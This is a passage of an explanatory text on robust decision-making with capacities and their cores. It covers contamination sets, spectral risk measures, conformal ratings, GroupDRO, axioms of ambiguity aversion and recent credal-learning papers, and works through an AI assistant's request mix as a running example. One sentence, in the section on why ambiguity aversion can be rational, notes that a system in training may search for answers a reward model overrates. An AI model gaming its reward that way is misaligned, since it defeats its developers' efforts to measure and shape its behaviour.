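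The result is a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of the sorted losses. If κ(u) is the weight on the loss at quantile u, where κ is increasing and averages 1, then *Bounds on Choquet Risk Measures in Finite Product Spaces with Ambiguous Marginals* gives the matching distortion as

g(t) = 1 − ∫ κ(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1 − t.

The weight κ(u) is 2u for the worse of two requests. For CVaR, it is 0 up to u = ε and 1/(1 − ε) above that. Increasing weights make g concave, which makes ν convex.

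If a capacity is not concave, its core can be empty. The 95th-percentile loss, a common figure in evaluations, is a Choquet integral whose upper capacity is 0 for events with probability up to 0.05 and 1 for all others. If the outcomes can be divided into events that small, any distribution in the core would have to give each of them probability 0, so the core is empty. Liu, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, note that an ordinary quantile is convex as a function of the losses only if it is the largest loss.

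The odds-ratio model is useful when the previous models don't fit. It has ν̄(A) = P(A)/(1 − ε + ε·P(A)), and its core contains the distributions under which the odds of every event rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.2, the assistant's worst case is 1.27, the mildest so far. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) shows that the pari-mutuel, contamination and odds-ratio models are all neighbourhoods of P, each under its own measure of distance.

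Probability intervals are useful when the developer is more certain of some probabilities than others. A distortion gives any two events with the same reference probability the same bounds, even if the developer estimated one probability from careful counts and guessed the other. Suppose the developer is sure that half of the requests are routine but has trouble telling difficult requests from hostile ones. The intervals could then be exactly 0.5 for routine, 0.2 to 0.4 for difficult and 0.1 to 0.3 for hostile. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* cites a 1994 result that the lower bounds on events implied by such intervals always form a convex capacity. The developer can find the worst case by giving every outcome its minimum probability and then assigning the remaining probability in order of loss, largest first, up to each maximum. In this example, the worst case is (0.5,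 0.2, 0.3), with an expected loss of 1.4.

### Possibility measures and conformal prediction

A possibility measure is defined by a function π that gives each outcome a rating between 0 and 1, with at least one outcome rated 1. The upper bound for an event is the highest rating of any outcome in it. Q is in the core when, for every t, the outcomes rated t or lower have a total probability of at most t under Q.

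For a possibility measure, the worst-case expected loss follows from the random-set picture of a capacity. The random set contains every outcome with possibility at least t, where t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These sets are nested, and the worst distribution comes from choosing the outcome with the largest loss in each, so the worst-case expected loss is the average of these largest losses over t. Liu and colleagues state more generally that every Choquet integral is an average of quantiles taken with the capacity. For a possibility measure, these quantiles are the largest losses in the nested sets.

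Conformal prediction, a method for putting error bars on any model's predictions, produces ratings of this kind. The developer chooses a score for how unusual a case is and computes it for n calibration cases. A new case gets the rating

π = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

The conformal prediction set at level 1 − α contains every outcome whose rating π is above α. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, the rating of its actual outcome is at most α with probability at most α. The developer can use π as a possibility measure only if some outcome is rated 1. If none is, no distribution satisfies the bounds, so the developer has to rescale π.

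The conformal guarantee looks like the condition for membership in the core, but it is weaker. It averages over the draw of the calibration cases, whereas the core is built from one particular draw, and an unlucky draw can exclude the true distribution. Chen and colleagues make this distinction when they explain why their own method, which borrows the calibration step from conformal prediction, needs a stronger inequality. This is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) bound, which limits the error of an entire empirical distribution curve at once. With m independent calibration cases and probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of scores above any threshold is within

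r = √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

of the true share. The same bound repairs the conformal capacity. If π is the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, plus r and capped at 1, the core contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. For 3,000 cases and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.025.

Every possible case has a conformal rating of at least 1/(n + 1), so the worst-case expected loss always puts at least that weight on the largest possible loss, and it is infinite if losses have no upper limit. The capacity accounts for sampling error but not for a later shift, because exchangeability fails when deployment differs from calibration. A developer who expects a shift has to widen the core, for instance by contamination.

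### Popular sets that are not cores

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball of radius r around P contains every Q with Σ Q(s)·log(Q(s)/P(s)) ≤ r. With finitely many outcomes, a core has flat sides and finitely many corners, while a KL ball has a curved boundary, so a core and a KL ball can't coincide unless the radius is 0 or large enough to include every distribution. Montes (2023), in *Neighbourhood models induced by the Euclidean distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence*, studied the lower bounds that such curved sets produce. The worst-case expectations of all functions determine the ball completely, but its bounds on the probabilities of events don't.

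Suppose three outcomes have losses 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely under the reference distribution, and the divergence ball around that distribution has radius 0.1. The worst distribution in the ball comes from multiplying each reference probability by e^(λ·loss) and rescaling, with λ chosen so that the divergence is exactly 0.1. Here λ is about 0.57, which gives probabilities of roughly (0.17, 0.30, 0.53) and an expected loss of 1.36.

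The ball can be replaced by the core of its lower envelope, the capacity that assigns each event its smallest probability in the ball. Within the ball, the probability of a loss of 2 is at most 0.552, and the probability of a loss of 1 or 2 is at most 0.862. With only three outcomes the envelope is convex, so the worst-case expected loss over the core is the Choquet integral, 0.862 + 0.552 = 1.41. The distribution that attains it is about (0.138, 0.310, 0.552), which lies outside the ball because its divergence is 0.134. The mean loss is 1, so the worst case exceeds the mean by 0.41 over the core and by 0.36 over the ball.

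The enlargement can be much worse for a Wasserstein ball, which limits the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If the same three outcomes are one unit apart on a line, in order of loss, and the radius is 0.1, the worst expected loss in the ball is 1.1, because each unit of movement raises the loss by at most 1. The envelope allows the probability of loss 2 to rise by 0.1, by moving 0.1 from the middle outcome, and the probability of loss 1 or 2 to rise by 0.1, by moving 0.1 from the first outcome to the middle. Each move alone reaches the limit of 0.1, so no distribution in the ball has both increases, but some member of the core does, and its expected loss is 1.2. With ten equally spaced outcomes and the same radius, the core raises the worst expected loss nine times as much as the ball does. There is no enlargement when all outcomes are equally far apart, because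 the Wasserstein ball is then a total variation ball and therefore a core.

Mixtures of groups are the third case. GroupDRO, a common training method, divides the data into G groups with distributions P₁, …, P_G and solves

min over θ of [ max over weights q of Σ q_g · E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ, s)] ],

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The inner maximum is at a corner, so the method minimises the loss on the worst group. As Caprio noted, the core of the envelope is generally larger than this set of mixtures. Suppose one group of customers sends routine, difficult and hostile requests in shares of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and another in shares of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The assistant's expected losses are 1.3 and 1.2, so GroupDRO assigns it 1.3. The core of the envelope also contains (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which combines the first group's hostile requests with the second group's low share of routine ones. Its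 expected loss is 1.5, though no mixture of the two groups could produce it. Compared with an assistant that always loses 1.4, this one wins under GroupDRO and loses under the core.

The same thing happens when a developer wants the worst CVaR over several groups. Liu and colleagues point out that this worst value is not a Choquet integral and is generally smaller than the CVaR computed from the envelope. For the two groups and the worst 80 per cent of cases, the larger of the two CVaRs is 1.625, but the envelope gives 1.875. For quantiles, however, they prove that the two values are equal, so the highest 95th-percentile loss over any set of distributions is the 95th percentile under the set's upper envelope. A developer who reports only a quantile therefore needs to keep only the bounds on events.

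With four or more outcomes, the envelope may not be convex. *Propagation of 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities on an Undirected Graph* (2013) explains that applications still usually use only convex capacities because convexity is the weakest property that readily gives simple closed formulas. Montes, Miranda and Vicig (2018), in *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities*, use linear programming to find convex capacities that are as close as possible to a given envelope without adding information. Replacing the envelope with one of these capacities enlarges the set a second time. There is rarely a reason to enlarge a KL ball in either way, because exponential weights already give its worst case directly.

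### Setting the size

A lecture for the BFA Society (2025) lists three things that the size parameter can represent: the proportion of contaminated data, the betting house's fee, or the distance from the original model. Only the first is a fact about the world that someone could try to estimate, and it can't be estimated from the training data. If training cases come from P* and deployment cases from (1 − ε*)·P* + ε*·R, the training data have the same distribution whatever ε* is. Chen and colleagues therefore treat ε as a robustness budget, not an estimate.

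Data from deployment help, but they only give a minimum. Suppose that after launch the mix of requests changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.25, 0.30). The assistant's expected loss rises from 1.1 to 1.45. Each family needs a different ε to include the new mix:

| Family | What determines ε | Smallest ε | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | Largest relative fall: difficult requests, 0.05/0.30 | 0.167 | 1.58 |
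| Likelihood-ratio bound | Largest relative rise: hostile requests, 0.30/0.20 | 0.333 | 1.65 |
| Total variation | Total probability moved | 0.10 | 1.50 |

At a common ε of 0.2, the worst cases ranged from 1.375 to 1.9. When each set is just large enough to contain the same shift, they range from 1.50 to 1.65, and the likelihood-ratio bound moves from least to most cautious. A developer with records of past shifts, between months or countries, can set the size this way. Doing so makes comparisons between families fairer, but the next shift may be larger than the earlier ones.

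A developer can instead choose ε by simulating a shift with the available data. Chen and colleagues held out geographic blocks of houses in one experiment, and in another they chose the setting with the best worst-case result on validation data. The choice of ε then depends on which shifts the developer thought to simulate.

### Unbounded losses and the bulk set

Many standard losses have no upper limit. Squared error grows without limit as the mistake gets larger, and so does cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, as the probability given to the correct answer approaches 0. The contamination formula then fails, because ε times the largest loss is infinite for any positive ε. Every decision has the same infinite worst case, so the worst case can't be used to choose between them. The same is true of every ambiguity set that includes contamination, such as a total variation ball. Earlier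 work avoided the problem by assuming that the outcomes themselves are bounded or by restricting the loss functions.

Chen and colleagues instead restrict the contamination to a "bulk" set that contains most of the data. They use one part of the data to fit a score, such as the distance from the centre measured in units of the data's own spread, which makes the bulk an ellipsoid. They use the other part, with m cases, to choose the smallest cut-off that includes a share 1 − γ + r of those cases, where r is the DKW margin. The bulk then includes at least a share 1 − γ of the training distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. With m = 3,000 and γ = δ = 0.05, the bulk must include about 97.5 per cent of the m cases. A rule of thumb such as "three standard deviations" doesn't guarantee how much of the distribution the bulk includes.

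The training objective is (1 − ε) times the mean loss inside the bulk plus ε times the largest loss inside it. For losses made of linear pieces, the maximum over an ellipsoid or a box has a closed form, and standard convex solvers can handle the whole problem.

What happens outside the bulk goes into a separate risk certificate. In the version that uses the root-mean-square loss M at deployment, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all decisions at once,

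deployment loss ≤ (1 − ε′)·(mean in bulk) + ε′·(largest loss in bulk) + M·√τ.

Here ε′ combines two errors inside the bulk: the mismatch ε_c between the fitted reference and the true training distribution, and the share of the bulk's deployment cases that are contamination. If both are 0.1, ε′ is 1 − 0.9·0.9 = 0.19. τ bounds the probability outside the bulk at deployment, and equals (1 − ε*)·γ plus the contamination that falls outside. With ε* = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, √τ is about 0.21 if all the contamination falls inside the bulk and 0.38 if it all falls outside, so the last term adds 21% or 38% of the root-mean-square loss.

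The certificate requires non-negative losses and a finite M, so the contamination can't be completely arbitrary. It also requires ε_c to be less than 1. This fails when the true distribution is continuous and the reference is the raw list of data points, because the reference gives positive probability to individual points whose true probability is 0. A fitted, smooth reference can avoid this. A developer generally can't determine from training data what ε* and M are or where the contamination falls. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the result in that setting as a structural decomposition. It shows which quantities matter but doesn't yield a number for a safety case.

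### Experiments with bulk-calibrated contamination

The first experiment was a simulated newsvendor problem with five products. Each unit left over cost 3 and each unit short cost 8. Training demand followed a heavy-tailed distribution, and the test data added sudden spikes in 0, 10 or 20 per cent of cases. Over 100 repetitions with spikes, the contamination method gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of the cost than several KL methods and a Wasserstein method designed for outliers. Without spikes, a large ε was too cautious, but the best setting was about as good as the best rivals. The contamination method took 1.3 seconds in total, against 1.7 to 3.6 for the KL methods and 23.5 for the Wasserstein method. One KL method gave almost the same results at a radius of 5 as at 10, because a KL ball around a finite sample can only reweight the sampled cases and, beyond some radius,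 already contains every possible reweighting.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted California house prices with a linear model. They trained it on the eastern half of the state's data, tested it on the western fifth and left out the band between them. The test area therefore had a different mix of coastal and inland homes from the training area.

| Method | Mean absolute error (10,000 dollars) | Mean of the worst 2% of errors |
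|---|---|---|
| Contamination with bulk set | 10.7 | 23.9 |
| Wasserstein | 12.3 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary training | 12.7 | 27.7 |
| CVaR | 13.0 | 27.2 |
| Ridge regression | 13.2 | 27.7 |

CVaR had a higher mean error than ordinary training, which is unsurprising because reweighting eastern houses can't produce combinations of location and price that exist only in the west. The shape of the bulk also mattered. A single ellipsoid over features and prices together would have preserved the eastern relationship between them, so Chen and colleagues used an ellipsoid for the features and a separate interval for prices. But some of the contamination method's advantage may come from its reference distribution, which was a fitted statistical model of the data. No other DRO method in the comparison had this extra fitting step.

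The third experiment involved classifying online comments from the CivilComments data set. The main measure was accuracy on the worst of 16 slices defined by the identity group mentioned and the correct label. The method combined contamination with GroupDRO through discounting, a technique from the theory of belief functions for handling a source that may be unreliable. If the source supplies a set of distributions and is unreliable with probability ε, the discounted set contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on a distribution from the source's set and weight ε on any distribution. The worst-case expected loss is (1 − ε) times the worst case over the source's set plus ε times the largest loss. For the two customer groups and ε = 0.1, that is 0.9·1.3 + 0.1·4 = 1.57. Discounting multiplies every lower bound except that of the certain event by 1 − ε, and it keeps a convex capacity convex.

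| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-slice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted GroupDRO with bulk set | 0.828 | 0.516 |
| GroupDRO | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| GroupDRO on the same filtered data | 0.768 | 0.453 |
| χ²-divergence DRO | 0.798 | 0.247 |
| CVaR | 0.835 | 0.230 |
| Ordinary training | 0.891 | 0.022 |

Removing cases outside the bulk made no difference by itself, so the gain over GroupDRO came from the contamination term. That term raised mean and worst-slice accuracy by about 0.06 each, which suggests that it improved the classifier overall rather than specifically protecting the worst slice. An accuracy of 0.516 on a question with two possible answers is also barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

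All of these models were linear. For the comments, Chen and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on fixed counts of word fragments, so that differences would come from the training objective and not from learned features. This leaves open whether the ranking would hold for a fine-tuned language model, whose features can change in response to the objective. They also approximated the largest loss with a smooth maximum over small batches, and a batch may not contain the worst case in the bulk. The amount of data is another limit, because certifying γ = δ = 0.05 takes at least 738 held-out cases by the DKW formula, and halving γ takes four times as many.

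### Sets learned from ensembles and annotators

Several credal methods from 2026 derive the size of the set from disagreement, either between models or between people. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) trains several classifiers on CVaR objectives of different strengths. One classifier learns only from the half of each batch with the highest loss, another from the whole batch, and the rest from shares in between. For a new input, the lowest and highest probabilities that the classifiers give each class form probability intervals, so the resulting set is the core of a convex capacity. It contains all mixtures of the classifiers' predictions and usually other distributions too. Wang and colleagues report that the set's width is more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs and deciding when to abstain than the width of sets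 from earlier credal classifiers. However, the set describes uncertainty about the label of one input, not about the mix of inputs at deployment. The developer also still has to choose the strongest CVaR level, which is one half by default.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) builds a set for each training example from its annotations. If seven of ten annotators label a picture "cat", two "dog" and one "fox", the set contains every distribution that gives "cat" at least 0.7. This is a contamination set with ε = 0.3 around the distribution that gives "cat" probability 1. Under cross-entropy, the worst case puts the remaining 0.3 on the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. If the model predicts 0.8 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", the loss is 0.84 under the annotators' actual shares and 1.05 in the worst case. The classifier has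 two output layers, one trained on the worst case and one on the best case, and the distance between their predictions measures the remaining uncertainty.

Their guarantee assumes that the set contains the true distribution of labels. The construction doesn't ensure this because it ignores the number of annotators, so 7 votes out of 10 and 700 out of 1,000 give the same set. If 60 per cent of all potential annotators would choose "cat", ten annotators have a 38 per cent chance of giving it seven or more votes, and the set then excludes the true distribution. If only three annotators vote and they all agree, the set has a single member. A developer could lower the bound by a margin for sampling error, as the DKW step does for the bulk.

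In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) combine uncertainty about labels with uncertainty about inputs. They pair each plausible distribution of inputs, such as the patients of one hospital, with each annotator's way of labelling, and take all mixtures of the pairs. Robust training minimises the loss on the worst pair, as in GroupDRO, so this set too is generally not a core. Its size is the largest total variation distance between two members. They prove that, when the input distribution is fixed, this size equals the highest rate of disagreement between any two annotators, which a developer can measure directly. If no two annotators disagree on more than 12 per cent of cases and losses are between 0 and 1, changing the annotator changes the expected loss by at most 0.12.

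When the inputs change as well, that measurement can be too low. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated two annotators who disagree only about inputs between two thresholds, and compared pairs of input distributions that were always about 0.38 apart. The distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels rose sharply when the inputs fell between the thresholds. A disagreement rate measured on ordinary requests can therefore be small even though annotators would disagree about most of the requests that arrive later. Where all annotators make the same mistake, the measured size is zero even though the labels are wrong.

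## Reasons for and against using a core

A core is convenient because sorting the losses once gives the worst case, and the common families have closed-form formulas. There are two arguments that a core is also the right kind of set, one from Schmeidler's axioms on preferences and the other from a theorem about risk measures in finance. Both rely on the same condition about losses that rise and fall together, which a developer sometimes has good reason to reject.

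### From preferences to a capacity

Economists often defend a decision rule by proving that it is the only one that satisfies a list of conditions on choices. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe a standard list due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. Each option gives a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. A person must rank all options consistently, and must rank an option at least as high as another if it is at least as good in every state. Two other conditions are technical. The last condition, independence, requires that a person who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Anyone who satisfies all these conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

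Independence is hard to defend when the odds are unknown. Schmeidler's example has two coins, one shown by many tests to be fair and one never tested. A bet on heads and a bet on tails look equally good for the untested coin. If a fair toss decides which of these two bets a person holds, the person has a known even chance of the prize however the untested coin lands. Independence implies that this mixture is worth as much as either bet, but someone who distrusts the untested coin can sensibly prefer the mixture.

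Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) requires independence only when f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic. The bets on heads and tails pay off in opposite states, so they are not comonotonic, and the weaker axiom lets the person prefer the mixture. Under the axioms, the person ranks options by the Choquet integral of utility with respect to a unique capacity ν. If ν(heads) = ν(tails) = 0.4 and the prize is worth 1, each bet is worth 0.4 and the mixture 0.5. Schmeidler calls a person averse to uncertainty (later authors say "ambiguity") if a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. This makes the capacity convex, so the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the probabilities in its core.

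Gilboa and Schmeidler assume a weaker version of independence, which covers only mixtures with an option that is equally good in every state. Together with ambiguity aversion and the routine conditions, it yields a unique closed convex set of distributions, but this set can be a KL ball, a Wasserstein ball or the mixtures of a few groups. Their axioms therefore support DRO in general, and only the comonotonic axiom restricts the set to a core.

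### Losses that are worst in the same cases

The comonotonic condition can also be put in terms of numbers. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, cite a theorem that Schmeidler proved in 1986 about rules I that turn an outcome function into a single number. Such a rule is a Choquet integral exactly when it never falls as outcomes rise, gives 1 to the constant 1, and satisfies

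I(X + Y) = I(X) + I(Y) whenever X and Y are comonotonic.

In finance, the reason for this condition is that two comonotonic positions can't hedge each other, so holding both should earn no discount. The condition is also useful to developers. If privacy losses and safety losses both grow as requests get harder, two teams can compute the two worst cases separately and add them.

The two customer groups from the comparison with GroupDRO show what can go wrong. Let X be a loss of 1 on hostile requests only, and Y a loss of 1 on difficult and hostile requests. X and Y are comonotonic.

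| Loss | First group (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | Second group (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| X + Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The separate worst cases for X and Y add up to 0.9, but neither group has an expected total loss above 0.8. This is because the first group is worse for X and the second is worse for Y, even though X and Y never move in opposite directions from one request to another. The core of the lower envelope gives a worst case of 0.9 for the total, as comonotonic additivity requires.

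The axiom is reasonable unless the developer knows that the errors in different bounds can't occur together. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler: a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis of it. A developer who knows that all traffic comes from these two groups would probably regret having planned for 0.9, which no mixture of them can produce. But if the bounds come from separate estimates, such as an audit of hostile requests and a survey of difficult ones, both estimates could be off by their full margins at once, so 0.9 is possible.

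### The spectral characterisation

The argument from finance starts with the problem of summarising losses under a reference distribution P. A risk measure is coherent if it has four properties: it never falls when losses rise, its value for a sum of two losses is at most the sum of their values, multiplying all losses by a positive number multiplies the measure by the same number, and adding a constant to all losses adds that constant to the measure. It is law-invariant if it depends only on how probable each size of loss is under P.

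*Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) states the main result, citing Shigeo Kusuoka and others. Suppose losses are bounded and P is atomless, meaning that every event of positive probability contains events of every smaller probability. Then every coherent, law-invariant risk measure that is additive over comonotonic losses is a spectral risk measure, so it is the worst-case expected loss over the core of a distortion of P.

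Acerbi (2001) proved in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent only if the weights κ(u) are non-negative, never decrease as losses grow and average 1. He shows why the weights can't decrease with two losses that rank four states in the same order except that the middle two are swapped. If the worse of the two middle positions has the smaller weight, the measured risk of the combined loss exceeds the sum of the two separate risks, which coherence doesn't allow.

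This is a strong result for a developer who accepts the premises, because it leaves only the curve κ to choose. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026), a robotics paper, adopts spectral measures and cites earlier arguments that their properties are rational. But the theorem doesn't help the developer choose κ. Acerbi regards every admissible curve as a legitimate attitude to risk and says purely financial arguments don't favour any of them.

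Law invariance is the more doubtful premise. A developer who wants a core because some parts of P are less reliable than others has to give up law invariance, for instance by using probability intervals.

The atomless condition also matters for short lists of outcomes. Suppose the developer with reference shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) knows that exactly half of the requests are routine and believes that the hostile share is between 0.1 and 0.2. The worst case over these distributions is coherent, law-invariant and additive over comonotonic losses, but it isn't spectral. The hostile share can be as high as 0.2 and the difficult share as high as 0.4, so a distortion g would need g(0.2) = 0.2 and g(0.3) = 0.4, and no concave g that starts at 0 has both values.

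### Bounds that people can dispute

Gilboa and Marinacci begin their survey with an invented couple, John and Lisa, who are both 70, smoke and have high cholesterol. Five online calculators put John's ten-year risk of heart disease between 25 and 53 per cent, and Lisa's between 11 and 27 per cent. The axioms of expected utility require John to adopt some probability but don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that admitting ignorance is more rational than basing an important decision on an arbitrary number.

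The best practical reason for a developer to use a core is probably that people can assess its bounds on the probabilities of events. John's range is a pair of such bounds, and a doctor can object that one calculator was built for younger patients. A security team can dispute the claim that at most 36 per cent of requests will be hostile, and can compare it with the logs. It is much harder to say whether a KL radius of 0.1 is too large.

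Readable bounds can still be arbitrary. The true risk can exceed the highest estimate from five calculators, and ν(A) = 0.8·P(A) sets the bound for every event using a single factor, 0.8, that nobody measured. Readability is an advantage only if someone has examined the bounds that determine the worst case. In the assistant example, these are the upper bounds on the probabilities of hostile requests and of difficult or hostile requests.

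### Objections to the Choquet model and to ambiguity aversion

The economist Mark Machina constructed bets that the Choquet model can't tell apart although people plausibly would. In one, an urn holds 50 balls numbered 1 or 2 and 50 numbered 3 or 4, with unknown proportions in each half. The first bet is worth 1, 2, 1 and 0 on the four numbers, and the second is worth 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their Choquet integrals are

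ν(1, 2 or 3) + ν(2) and ν(1, 2 or 3) + ν(3).

The description of the urn does not distinguish 2 from 3, so ν(2) = ν(3) and the bets are equally good. Yet the first bet depends on the unknown proportions in both halves of the urn, while the second depends only on those in the half with 3 and 4. A set with a curved boundary can capture this difference. If the set allows the split in one half to be far from even only when the split in the other is close to even, the first bet has the better worst case.

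Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, show that an older model, in which people evaluate uncertainty in stages, can accommodate all of Machina's cases. Chen and Schonger (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes*, ran three experiments on a later example, which compares ambiguity among low prizes with ambiguity among high ones. Participants were not indifferent, but they preferred ambiguity among the low prizes, the opposite of what Machina had expected. For a developer, the urn matters more than the experiments because it has the same structure as the customer groups. A capacity loses the set's information about which errors occur together.

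Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject ambiguity aversion itself. They argue that an ambiguity-averse person may let a sunk cost affect a later choice, or refuse free information because it would reverse a preference. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that it can be reasonable to refuse information in order to commit to a plan. On his account, information still has positive value, and calling the behaviour absurd expresses a preference among models. Al-Najjar and Weinstein didn't claim to have a complete alternative, and they grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methodology doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

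One explanation of the Ellsberg choices is that people learn to avoid bets whose odds someone else can rig, and then apply the habit to urns that nobody has rigged. On this account, ambiguity aversion is rational when someone can rig the odds and a mistake when nobody has. This is more useful to a developer than the dispute about rationality, because some of the changes an AI system faces are rigged and others aren't. Hostile users can rig the odds by watching how an assistant responds and changing their requests. A system in training does something similar when it searches for answers that a reward model overrates. A seasonal change in traffic doesn't react to the assistant, so planning for its worst form needs another justification, such as a harm too large to risk.

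### Other rules for the same core

Oyama separates the uncertainty in the worst-case rule, represented by the set of distributions, from the aversion to it, represented by taking the minimum. A developer can therefore accept a core but reject the rule. We can compare the alternatives by using the contamination core with ε = 0.2 and adding a compromise version to the two assistants. The last three columns give the expected loss at each corner of the core, where all of the spare 0.2 of probability goes to one kind of request.

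| Version | Losses on a, b, c | Spare 0.2 on a | Spare 0.2 on b | Spare 0.2 on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0, 1, 4 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| Cautious | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Compromise | 0.6, 1.1, 2.7 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.48 |

**Minimax regret**, which goes back to Leonard Savage, compares each version with the best available one under the same distribution and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The compromise never falls short by more than 0.28, compared with 0.32 for the cautious version and 0.48 for the standard one. Some methods for training on unreliable rewards also use regret. One drawback is that adding a version nobody would deploy can change which version is selected.

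**E-admissibility**, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps every version that is best under at least one distribution in the core. The standard version is best if the spare probability goes to routine requests, and the cautious one is best if it goes to hostile requests. The compromise is never best, because splitting traffic evenly at random between the other two would give losses of 0.6, 1.1 and 2.6, which is better on hostile requests and equal on the rest. Both the standard and cautious versions remain, so the developer needs another reason to pick one.

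**Smooth ambiguity**, from Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, assigns weights to the distributions and averages a curved function of the expected loss under each. Suppose the three corners have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that their weighted average is the reference distribution, and the function is the square. The standard version then has the lowest score. A steep enough curve would favour the cautious version, because the largest expected loss would dominate the average. The developer has to supply the weights, and a developer who could do so with confidence would have little need for a core.

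**Penalised preferences**, also called variational preferences, let an imaginary opponent choose the distribution but subtract a penalty for implausible choices. The worst-case rule is the special case with no penalty inside the core and an infinite penalty outside it. Suppose the opponent can use any contamination share up to 0.2, and the penalty is twice that share. For the standard version, a share of 0.2 raises the loss by 0.58 and carries a penalty of 0.40, so the score is 1.10 + 0.58 − 0.40 = 1.28. For the compromise, the same share raises the loss by only about 0.31, which is less than the penalty, so the opponent uses no contamination and the score stays at the mean of 1.17.

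| Rule | Standard | Cautious | Compromise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean under P | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.17 | Standard |
| Worst case over the core | 1.68 | 1.20 | 1.48 | Cautious |
| Largest regret | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Compromise |
| E-admissibility | Sometimes best | Sometimes best | Never best | Standard or cautious |
| Smooth ambiguity, squared | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.39 | Standard |
| Penalised, rate 2 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.17 | Compromise |

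Each version is the best choice under some decision rule, even though the facts about the traffic are the same. Not knowing the distribution is therefore not enough reason to use the worst-case rule. That rule suits a developer who has to promise that expected loss will stay below a limit, or who faces an opponent. For routine product decisions, a rule based on regret or a penalty will often make more sense.

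### Separating risk from ambiguity

A spectral measure puts extra weight on large losses, but that weight doesn't show whether the developer doubts P or trusts it completely and cares more about severe failures. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which risk aversion alone changes the best prediction. Two labels have known probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the best prediction under ordinary cross-entropy is (0.8, 0.2). If only the part of the loss above 0.5 counts, as it does inside a CVaR calculation, the best prediction is about (0.61, 0.39).

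Löhr and colleagues set the two attitudes separately, using a CVaR level to control aversion to large losses and a credal set for each input to represent doubt about the label. They start from a KL ball with radius log(1/α)/e, where α is a plausibility threshold and e measures how many similar cases the training data contain. With α = 0.1, 23 similar cases give a radius of 0.1, and 230 give 0.01. They then turn the lowest and highest probability of each class in the ball into a probability interval, so the final set is a core. They report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, under distribution shift and in reinforcement learning, with little loss of average performance.

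Capacities allow the same separation. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, give axioms for a model that applies a distortion g to a capacity instead of a probability. For the assistant, the contamination bounds are 0.60 for a difficult or hostile request and 0.36 for a hostile one. Applying the CVaR distortion for the worst 80 per cent of cases raises them to 0.75 and 0.45, and the expected loss becomes 0.75 + 3·0.45 = 2.10. The developer can report that doubt about the traffic raised the expected loss from 1.10 to 1.68 and that concern for severe losses added another 0.42, whereas a single distortion with the same total would not show the two increases separately.

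### Which facts are bounds on events?

Before choosing a core, a developer can write down everything they know about the unreliable source and check whether each fact is a minimum or maximum probability for some event.

| What the developer knows | Bound on an event? | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 per cent of requests will be unlike anything in the logs | Yes | Upper bound of 0.05 |
| The reward model picks the answer people prefer in at least 90 per cent of pairs | Yes | Lower bound of 0.9 |
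| The reward model's average error is zero | No | Constraint on a mean |
| Its errors grow with the length of the answer | No | Constraint on a correlation |
| Requests will shift only to similar requests | No | Wasserstein ball |
| All traffic comes from one of two customer groups | No | Worst case over the two groups |

A correlation sometimes passes the test. If the share of requests that come from new users and the share that are hostile are both known exactly, the correlation between the two traits depends only on the probability of one event, that a request has both. This doesn't work for quantities that can take many values, such as length.

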